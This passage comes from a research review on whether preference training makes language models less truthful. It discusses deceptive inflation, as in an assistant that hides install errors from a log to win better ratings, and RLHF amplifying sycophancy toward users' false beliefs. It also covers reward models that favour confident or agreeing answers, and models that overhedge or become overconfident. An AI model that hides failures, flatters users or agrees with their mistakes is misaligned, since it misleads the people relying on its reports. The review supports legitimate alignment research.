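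These studies do not address what happens when the raters are wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score represents the raters' judgment, so a fall in the score means that people would like the answers less, and a new round of human ratings would reveal this. They say the main limitation of their study is the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. If raters consistently prefer a false "yes", new ratings will also favour it and so will not expose the reward model's error.

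### When raters see only part of the facts

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who cannot see everything that matters. In their model, a rater observes part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the result by the value she expects it to have. The overestimation error is the amount by which this apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the opposite case. Averaged over everything the system does,

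apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

RLHF maximises apparent value, while the best possible system maximises true value. If neither system maximises both, the RLHF system has the higher apparent value and the lower true value. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, so it must have more overestimation than the best possible system, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call more overestimation combined with higher apparent value *deceptive inflation*, and less underestimation combined with lower true value *overjustification*. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

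One of their examples is an assistant that installs CUDA, a software package for Nvidia graphics cards, while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log does not mention CUDA, the user cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. For illustration, suppose the user values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she scores it at −1.2. Hiding the error therefore earns a better score than showing it, although the true outcome is worse. She would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% before showing the error scored better.

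Overjustification occurs when the rater is too suspicious. In a companion example, a successful installation prints no message, and the user suspects that the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long log that she would rather not read, which makes her belief more accurate but leaves her worse off.

The same reasoning applies to a rater who can read a whole answer but cannot check it. If correct answers are worth one point and wrong ones nothing, and the rater simply accepts or rejects each answer, the equation becomes

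approval rate − accuracy = share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected.

If approval rises by ten points while accuracy stays the same, raters may be accepting more false answers. They may also be rejecting fewer true ones, perhaps because the model now explains them better. The ratings alone do not show which has happened, so researchers need to count how many false answers raters accept and how many true ones they reject.

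The theorem compares the RLHF system with the best possible one, not with the model before training, so RLHF could improve a model's true performance and still produce deceptive inflation in this sense. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who computes expected values and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Their experiments used simulated raters in small environments. Building the rater's limited view into the reward model led to the best behaviour in three of four cases, but this required knowing exactly what the rater believed. Another remedy, hindsight feedback, lets raters see the consequences before they judge.

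### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact condition for one kind of falsehood. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that don't. Let p be the share of endorsing answers before training, m₁ the average of exp(reward/β) among them, and m₀ the same average among the other answers. At the optimum, training changes the share of endorsing answers by

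p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Sycophancy on a prompt therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the woman in the example has said that she thinks the medicine is safe, m₁ is 20.1, m₀ is 5.0 and Z is 8.0, and the formula gives the rise from 20% to 50%. If a model almost never endorses the false belief before training, the increase is small unless the difference in reward is very large.

When optimisation is weak, sycophancy rises if endorsing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections, and falls if they have a lower one. When optimisation is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3. With weaker optimisation (β = 2), training reduces sycophancy. With stronger optimisation (β = 0.5), training increases it, even though corrections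 still have the higher mean reward. A test after light training may therefore fail to predict the result of stronger training.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in mean reward back to the raters. They consider every pairing of an endorsing answer with a correcting one, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer. If this average is positive, endorsing answers have the higher mean reward. Endorsing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.1, because their strong dislike of the endorsing answer in the tenth pairing outweighs their mild preference in the other nine.

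This result assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. If their choices do not fit it, the result holds only if the preference for endorsement is large enough to outweigh the reward model's error. The formula for the change in sycophancy also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

Raters may prefer answers that endorse a user's mistaken view because agreeing seems kinder, as some preference experiments suggest, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, user feedback should produce more sycophancy than feedback from independent annotators.

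They tested whether differences in reward predict changes in behaviour, using factual questions in which the user suggested or insisted on a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher mean reward on about 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The same optimisation can therefore make a model more truthful on most prompts and less truthful on a large minority, and an overall average would not show this difference.

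In the theory, the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is β · log(m₁/m₀) whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. In the medicine example, this penalty takes 0.70 points off the reward for the false yes. The false yes then stays at a 20% share, and the correct answer's share rises from 50% to 74%. However, a developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and optimisation may find answers that the detector misses.

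### Why theory cannot give the size of the effect

None of these results shows how large the effect is in a deployed chatbot. Calculating that would require the mix of answers before training, the reward for each, the strength of the optimisation, and how often users ask questions that raters cannot check. The 30–40% figure cannot be used instead, because every prompt in that test contained a mistake and the researchers had specified that half the answers should endorse it and half should correct it. A small difference in reward can determine whether accuracy rises or falls. In the medicine example with β at 0.5, lowering the reward for the false yes from 1.5 to 1.2 turns a four-point fall in accuracy into a ten-point rise, although the share of false answers still grows from 20% to 36%.

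## Experiments on what people and reward models prefer

Researchers can measure preferences without training a chatbot. They take a fixed set of answers that differ in some property, such as confidence or agreement with the user, and record which ones people or reward models prefer.

### Agreement and truthfulness in existing comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began with choices that people had already made. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of a public dataset collected by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer showed more of each of 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature counted in people's choices:

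P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if both show it equally. Each α is the weight of that feature. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in reward. It correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on new comparisons, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

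Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, although assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%.

When agreement and truthfulness conflict, their weights favor different answers. Suppose that agreement alone would give an answer a 56% chance of winning and truthfulness alone would give it 54%. Other things being equal, a false answer that agrees with the user would then beat a true answer that disagrees 52% of the time. The difference in reward is only 0.08, but with β at 0.1 the optimal model from the reweighting formula would more than double the odds of the false answer over the true one.

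The regression does not show that people prefer falsehoods, because agreement with the user's preferences includes ordinary helpfulness, such as giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe. In addition, GPT-4 judged truthfulness without a fact-checker, and random mistakes in its labels would make truthfulness look less important to raters than it was.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues then tested cases in which a truthful response has to disagree with the user. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, assigned to each one. The easiest group included "Sound can travel through a vacuum", and the hardest included "the sun is yellow when viewed from space".

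For each misconception, the researchers instructed a model to write a deceptive paragraph supporting it, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared this paragraph with two kinds of truthful reply: a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", and a paragraph explaining the user's mistake.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the falsehood to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Much of that gap may be due to detail, because the falsehood was a full paragraph and the correction was a single sentence. The reward model usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the falsehood 45% of the time.

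Five crowdworkers also compared each falsehood with the explained correction, producing 1,330 judgments. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so the test measures how well outsiders can tell a good argument for the truth from a good argument for a falsehood, not how much people like being agreed with.

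This test was harder than ordinary annotation because each falsehood was the best of thousands of attempts, while the corrections were not selected this way. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. The 45% therefore indicates how often this reward model might favor a falsehood from a very persuasive model on difficult topics, not how often raters reward falsehoods in everyday training data.

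### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested its hypothesis about confident wording. The researchers had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction was to use a cautious and uncertain tone, and another was to use an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

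| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers reported a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the cautious, plain and authoritative answers in the reverse of the researchers' order. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught only about 9% of the faulty authoritative answers, compared with 57% of the faulty cautious ones. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned a fixed fee for each pair of answers, so careful checking took time without earning them more.

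The figures come from only about 60 answers per instruction. The gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore about seven answers, and the true error rates of the two tones may be closer than this. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The results do not support the related hypothesis that complex language makes content seem more accurate, because crowdworkers reported about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

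Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness, and the cautious answers received the lowest ratings. The correlation doesn't show whether good answers seem more assertive or whether assertiveness raises ratings. The lower ratings for cautious answers are better evidence that it does, but the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and people dislike refusals.

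A separate experiment with 900 answers estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Crowdworkers also supplied the error labels and probably missed many errors, so the effect may be small because raters didn't notice mistakes rather than because they didn't care about them. Ratings also rose with length until repetition became a problem.

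Some of these biases depend on how researchers ask for the rating. When people first checked an answer for specific errors, their quality scores tracked those errors more closely than did the scores of people who only rated quality. A checklist could therefore make annotator feedback more sensitive to accuracy, although it would not help with errors that annotators miss. Asking about each type of error separately also doesn't fully separate the judgments. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in an answer when researchers showed it under the wrong prompt, even though its facts had not changed.

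### Hedging and length in current reward models

A reward model trained on such choices can inherit their biases, but developers can filter the data or correct for a known bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard, which ranks reward models by how well they pick the better answer. They mostly used questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, so they could reword an answer without changing whether it was right.

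One experiment tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Hedging only the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy in choosing it by an average of 22.6%. A reward model that can tell which answers are correct might reasonably prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, but all five reward models also preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge, when the hedge should have been an advantage.

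A chatbot that optimises such a reward earns more of it by dropping the hedge, whether its answer is right or wrong, much as a model gains by guessing under binary grading. The result also provides some of the missing evidence for the claim that reward models favour confident answers over hedged ones.

Fein and colleagues also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence on questions where it can identify the right answer and low confidence where it can't. The correlation between the favoured label and the reward model's accuracy was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for the oldest.

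Length has a less consistent effect. The researchers compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 184 words, with short correct solutions averaging 171 words and padded correct ones averaging 477. The oldest reward model, released in 2023, did no better than chance with the short version but picked the padded one at a high rate. Several newer models did worse with the padded version, sometimes preferring the shorter wrong solution. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected.

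It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a reward model favours longer answers. Length is only one of several surface features that can affect the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also studies paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. Some public leaderboards adjust people's votes for such features.

### Reward models and mistaken users

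Fein and colleagues tested reward models' agreement with users by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. The table lists how often each reward model then favoured the user's answer.

| Reward model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
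| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The DeBERTa model favoured the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user had named it, so much of its failure seems to be instability rather than deference to the user. The AllenAI model shows deference more clearly, since it almost always favoured the user's answer when it was right and still did so more than half the time when it was wrong. The newer models' figures are broadly similar to those of Shapira and colleagues, who used a different method and found higher average rewards for endorsing a mistake on 30–40% of prompts.

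Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction reduced the length bias. However, the corrected reward models were only slightly better at picking the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, with average accuracy rising from 62.1% to 62.8%.

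The method did not work for agreement. Any correction that made the reward models less likely to follow mistaken users also made them less likely to follow users who were right, or had other drawbacks. What a user says is often good evidence about the answer, so a reward model can't simply ignore it.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Most of these tests use questions with known answers, but people also ask chatbots questions that often have no factual answer, such as whether they treated a friend badly. For these questions, sycophancy means affirming what the user did when sound advice would challenge it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for leaving out how people perceive the replies. Two experiments in an October 2025 preprint had already measured this perception, and a larger version of the study appeared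 in *Science* in March 2026.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder describes one case in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

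The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the comparison. The human replies came from professional advice columnists and popular Reddit comments. Of the replies that took a clear position on general requests for advice, 39% endorsed what the person had done, and the models' average rate was 47% higher. The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to the top-voted comment. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Disagreeing with one online community is weaker evidence of error than answering a factual question incorrectly.

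The *Science* article reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and the preprint gives the designs and results of two. The researchers registered their plans for these experiments in advance. In the first, 804 people each imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. They read either a GPT-4o reply saying they were in the right or a rewritten version that agreed with the Reddit verdict that they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and the rest to treat them as unjustified. The table shows the average effect of the affirming reply or chatbot.

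| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

The gain in rated quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect on people's judgment of their own conduct was larger, about two points for imagined conflicts and one point for conflicts of their own. A developer who looked only at the quality ratings would see a modest improvement but miss the change in users' judgment. The developer would not learn of it from participants' descriptions either, because participants called the affirming chatbot objective or fair about as often as the other one.

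The second experiment compared the approving chatbot with an unusually harsh one, which had to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A chatbot that weighed both sides might have received better ratings than the harsh one and had a smaller effect on people's judgment. The experiment also did not establish who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology. The first experiment at least had the Reddit verdict as an outside standard. Both experiments measured what people said they would do after one reading or conversation, not whether they later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

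### From a biased reward to a trained model

These preferences show the direction of a bias in the training signal, but they are not enough to predict how a trained model will behave. Sharma and colleagues found mixed results even with a single reward model. They had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 replies to each prompt and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best. As the number of replies grew, the chosen ones became less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to give flattering feedback on work users said they liked.

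The same reward model also often chose false replies when truthful ones were available. It chose less sycophantic replies when the researchers added a request for truthfulness before the conversation it was scoring. In another test, a model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. For about 25% of these misconceptions, none of the replies was truthful, so even a perfect judge of truth would have chosen a false one. The Claude 2 reward model chose a false reply for about 75%. Optimising against it can therefore reduce sycophancy but still leave much more of it than a better reward would.

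Some of the sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so preferences cannot be its only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. That further training includes imitation of written answers as well as training on preferences, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Researchers have to compare the same model immediately before and after the feedback stage to isolate that effect.

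## Benchmark scores before and after training

The most direct way to check whether preference training affects truthfulness is to give a model the same test before and after training. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT and GPT-4 and reported that both models had become more truthful. A later study of smaller open models found that they became less truthful. The studies used different feedback for training, and their tests scored cautious answers differently.

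### Ratings and truthfulness in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt that helped it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. These ratings are weak evidence about accuracy, because nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and only 12% were general-knowledge questions.

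The raters also looked for made-up content in tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. Human feedback should be good at reducing this kind of error, because a rater can check a summary against the source text. However, the figures compare the pretrained model with the finished one, so supervised fine-tuning may account for much of the fall.

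Ouyang and colleagues published TruthfulQA scores for each stage of training. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and language models trained as judges scored the answers. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. The ordinary prompt contained six sample questions with answers. The cautious prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

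| Stage | Ordinary prompt: truthful | Ordinary prompt: truthful and informative | Cautious prompt: truthful | Cautious prompt: truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained only | 28% | 25% | 57% | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 52% | 27% | 67% | 26% |
| After PPO | 76% | 75% | 88% | 38% |
| After PPO mixed with pretraining (InstructGPT) | 71% | 69% | 82% | 49% |

With the ordinary prompt, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of answers that were truthful by 23 points, but the share that were both truthful and informative by only two, so nearly all of the gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers. Reinforcement learning then raised both shares to about 75%, so in this case optimising for raters' preferences made the answers more truthful.

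The results are less favorable with the cautious prompt, where half of the largest model's answers after PPO were truthful but uninformative. For the 6-billion-parameter version, the share of truthful answers rose from 41% for GPT-3 to 93% after PPO, but the share that were both truthful and informative fell from 21% to 19%.

The way TruthfulQA's questions were chosen puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but this explains little of the improvement. The improvement was only a couple of points smaller on the questions not screened against GPT-3.

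The model in the last row of the table was trained differently because plain PPO damaged other skills. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of questions about short passages, GPT-3 scored 70 out of 100 when it saw examples first, and the plain PPO model scored 52. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning brought the score back to 70. Raters liked the models trained with and without this text about equally, so their preferences barely reflected the plain PPO model's loss of about a quarter of its reading score.

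Ouyang and colleagues also told their raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict it. It was less careful when a question contained a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no hard evidence supported them.

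### GPT-4 and the loss of calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar improvement. The pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but its score rose greatly after post-training. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement may be memorisation. The model does not seem to have gained much knowledge, since its average score on multiple-choice exam questions was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after it. A model can improve on TruthfulQA just by no longer choosing familiar sayings, such as "you can't teach an old dog new tricks", over literal truths it already knew.

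Post-training also made GPT-4 worse calibrated. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave to each option with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely in the pretrained model and much less closely in the post-trained one.

Under the reweighting formula, training can make calibration worse without changing accuracy. Suppose that, on many two-option questions, a pretrained model gives one option a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. If training adds one point of reward to that option, with β at 0.5, its probability rises to about 95%. The model still chooses the same options and is still right 70% of the time, but its confidence is now about 25 points too high.

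*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interprets the same plots as a trade-off in which post-training reduces false statements but worsens calibration. It also notes that the plots show calibration on multiple-choice questions, not in the text a model writes.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers also asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 to list several possible answers and then state how confident they were. They applied a single correction to each model's stated confidences, making them all more or less extreme. On three sets of questions, the corrected confidences were generally better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with less than half the expected calibration error. The models therefore still had information about their own uncertainty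 after RLHF, but users normally see a model's words rather than its token probabilities, so those who never ask how confident it is may not benefit.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) claims that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, but it relies on the GPT-4 plots in OpenAI's report, so it is not independent confirmation. It attributes part of this harm to the chat format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

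### A fall in truthfulness in small open models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four open models on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless replies. The models were Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the preferred reply in every pair, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model. They tested each model before training, after supervised fine-tuning, after PPO and after DPO.

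The truthfulness test was the single-answer, multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. Each question came with four or five options, and the model had to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both methods.

The reported 25% fall in truthfulness is almost certainly relative to the starting score. On a test of ethical judgment, the models' average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Li and colleagues call this a 31% improvement, though the average drop is 17.5 percentage points. If they calculated the truthfulness figure in the same way, a model with 40% accuracy would have dropped to 30%, not to 15%.

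Most of the fall in truthfulness occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before PPO or DPO began, although Li and colleagues list all three steps as harmful. A language model wrote the replies in the dataset, and a model that imitates even the preferred replies also learns their mistakes. The result is therefore stronger evidence against imitating preferred replies than against optimising for preferences afterwards.

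The test format may have added to the fall in scores. Before training, the smallest model failed to repeat any of the options in about 8% of its answers, and Llama-7B always repeated one. Li and colleagues do not give these rates for the trained models. If training made the models more conversational, some may have lost marks for answering in their own words.

The answer format also makes two other results in the study hard to interpret. After training, the models agreed with far more stereotyped statements about groups of people, and Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the reason. The models also labelled more immoral actions as wrong. Both tests asked for "Yes" or "No", and every action in the ethics test was wrong. A model that had become more likely to answer "Yes" would do worse on the first test and better on the second, even with no change in its bias or moral judgement.

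### Tracing the fall to training examples

Li and colleagues tried to identify which training examples had caused these changes. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a test answer would change if one training example had more weight. This avoids retraining the model for every example. They gave each example a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means the example pushed the model towards the change observed in testing. For PPO, they calculated the scores on the reward model instead of the language model.

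The average scores for truthfulness ranged from about −0.02 to 0.14, depending on the model and the training stage. Li and colleagues interpret a low average as a sign that a few examples cause most of the change, and they cite the average of 0.021 for the supervised fine-tuning of the largest Pythia model as an example. A low average could also occur if examples with opposite effects cancel out.

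Li and colleagues also picked examples that looked harmful to a human reader and checked their scores, which mostly agreed with intuition. One example is a question about the best-selling candy in the US, and neither of its two replies names a candy. They propose removing such examples from the training data but did not retrain the models without them. The analysis therefore suggests where the damage came from but does not establish the cause.

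### Scores for each stage of Tülu 3

Few developers publish scores for every stage of training. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI did so for its Tülu 3 models, which start from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports results after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

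| Model and stage | TruthfulQA | PopQA | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 46.8 | 29.3 | 65.9 | 12.4 |
| 8B, DPO | 56.1 | 29.3 | 68.7 | 33.5 |
| 8B, RLVR | 55.0 | 29.1 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| 70B, supervised fine-tuning | 55.7 | 48.6 | 78.9 | 26.3 |
| 70B, DPO | 67.9 | 46.3 | 83.3 | 49.6 |
| 70B, RLVR | 67.6 | 46.5 | 83.1 | 49.8 |
| 405B, supervised fine-tuning | not reported | 55.7 | 84.4 | 30.4 |
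| 405B, DPO | not reported | 55.4 | 86.6 | 49.8 |
| 405B, RLVR | not reported | 55.5 | 87.0 | 51.4 |

The TruthfulQA column gives the share of probability that the model assigns to the true options. PopQA tests factual recall with short questions, many of them about little-known people, places and works. AlpacaEval 2 is the closest of the four to a user rating. In it, another language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer, and the published win rate corrects for answer length.

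DPO raised the win rate by 19 to 23 points at every model size. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 and 12 points in the two models that had them, and MMLU scores rose by 2 to 4 points. Scores on PopQA, which tests factual recall, did not improve. The 8B model stayed at 29.3 on PopQA while its win rate nearly tripled, and the 70B model lost two points on PopQA while gaining 12 on TruthfulQA. Preference training seems to have made these models more appealing to the judge and better at avoiding common misconceptions, but no better at recalling obscure facts. RLVR, which used mathematics problems and precise instructions, changed the truthfulness and recall scores by about a point or less.

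These gains are only indirect evidence about human raters, because the preference data were mostly synthetic. Lambert and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, PopQA and MMLU to guide their choice of data and methods, which may have inflated the scores. They did search the training data for benchmark questions, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-4 and TruthfulQA.

### Why the results differ

Part of the contradiction arises because the results cover different stages of training. Li and colleagues found that most of the drop in scores occurred between the pretrained model and the fine-tuned one. The Tülu 3 scores start after fine-tuning, so they would not show a similar drop. The 8B model's score rose from 46.8 to 56.1 during DPO, but it might have been higher or lower than either figure before fine-tuning.

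The preference stage itself still had opposite effects in the two studies, plausibly because the feedback differed. OpenAI asked its contractors to consider truthfulness, whereas Li and colleagues used a general-purpose dataset that did not focus on truth. The reward models predicted raters' choices about equally well, with 69% accuracy in Li and colleagues' study and 70–72% in OpenAI's. The opposite effects may therefore be due to what the raters preferred rather than how well the reward models learned those preferences.

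Model size also matters, but it cannot explain all the differences in results. With the ordinary prompt, the finished InstructGPT models were truthful more often than GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters (by 43 points) and 6 billion (by 26 points), but slightly less often at 1.3 billion. The 8B Tülu model improved during preference training, while Li and colleagues' models of nearly the same size got worse. Li and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger models, but they did not test any.

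The result can also depend on how a test scores caution. Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test required the model to pick an answer, so it could not raise its score by admitting ignorance. On the version of TruthfulQA where models write their own answers, training a model to abstain more often can raise the share of its answers counted as truthful, even if it would choose no better among fixed options.

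Even the score before training is uncertain, because pretrained models respond poorly to direct questions. Changing only the prompt raised GPT-3's share of truthful answers from 28% to 57%, a bigger difference than many produced by training. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports the same difficulty in comparing training stages for Tülu 3 and the newer OLMo 3. The researchers had to give the pretrained models three sample answers, and they prepared versions with and without lists and bold type because the formatting could influence the replies.

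### When several things change at once

A difference in scores between two training stages reflects everything the developers changed between them. Tülu 3's DPO stage introduced preference labels, new prompts, and answers from other language models, and any of these could explain why its TruthfulQA score was higher than after supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4's post-training combined human feedback with rewards from other GPT-4 models that checked its replies against written rules, and OpenAI did not publish enough detail to separate their effects.

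OLMo 3, another open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is more transparent, but its training is no simpler. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents separate reasoning ("Think") and chat ("Instruct") models, each trained with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the chat model's fine-tuning starts from the already fine-tuned reasoning model, adds about 2.2 million examples, introduces software tool use and removes the written-out reasoning. Preference tuning then uses about 260,000 pairs, some of which a GPT model judged. The chat model's score "after supervised fine-tuning" therefore reflects two rounds of fine-tuning, and a change during preference tuning can't be credited to human raters.

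Comparisons between product generations are even less informative. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts, and GPT-4 scored 19 points higher on OpenAI's internal factual tests. Both improvements could come largely from better pretraining.

Researchers could isolate the effect of raters' preferences by training two copies of the same fine-tuned model on identical prompts and pairs of answers. One copy would learn from the raters' actual choices, and the other from choices assigned at random. If both copies improved equally on TruthfulQA, the raters' preferences could not explain the improvement.

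## Training experiments with simulated users

Researchers can isolate more of the effect of feedback by training one working chatbot only to satisfy users, then testing it on questions whose answers the researchers wrote. Doing this with real users would be expensive and could mislead them about their money or health, so several groups have used other language models to simulate users.

### A shop with known facts

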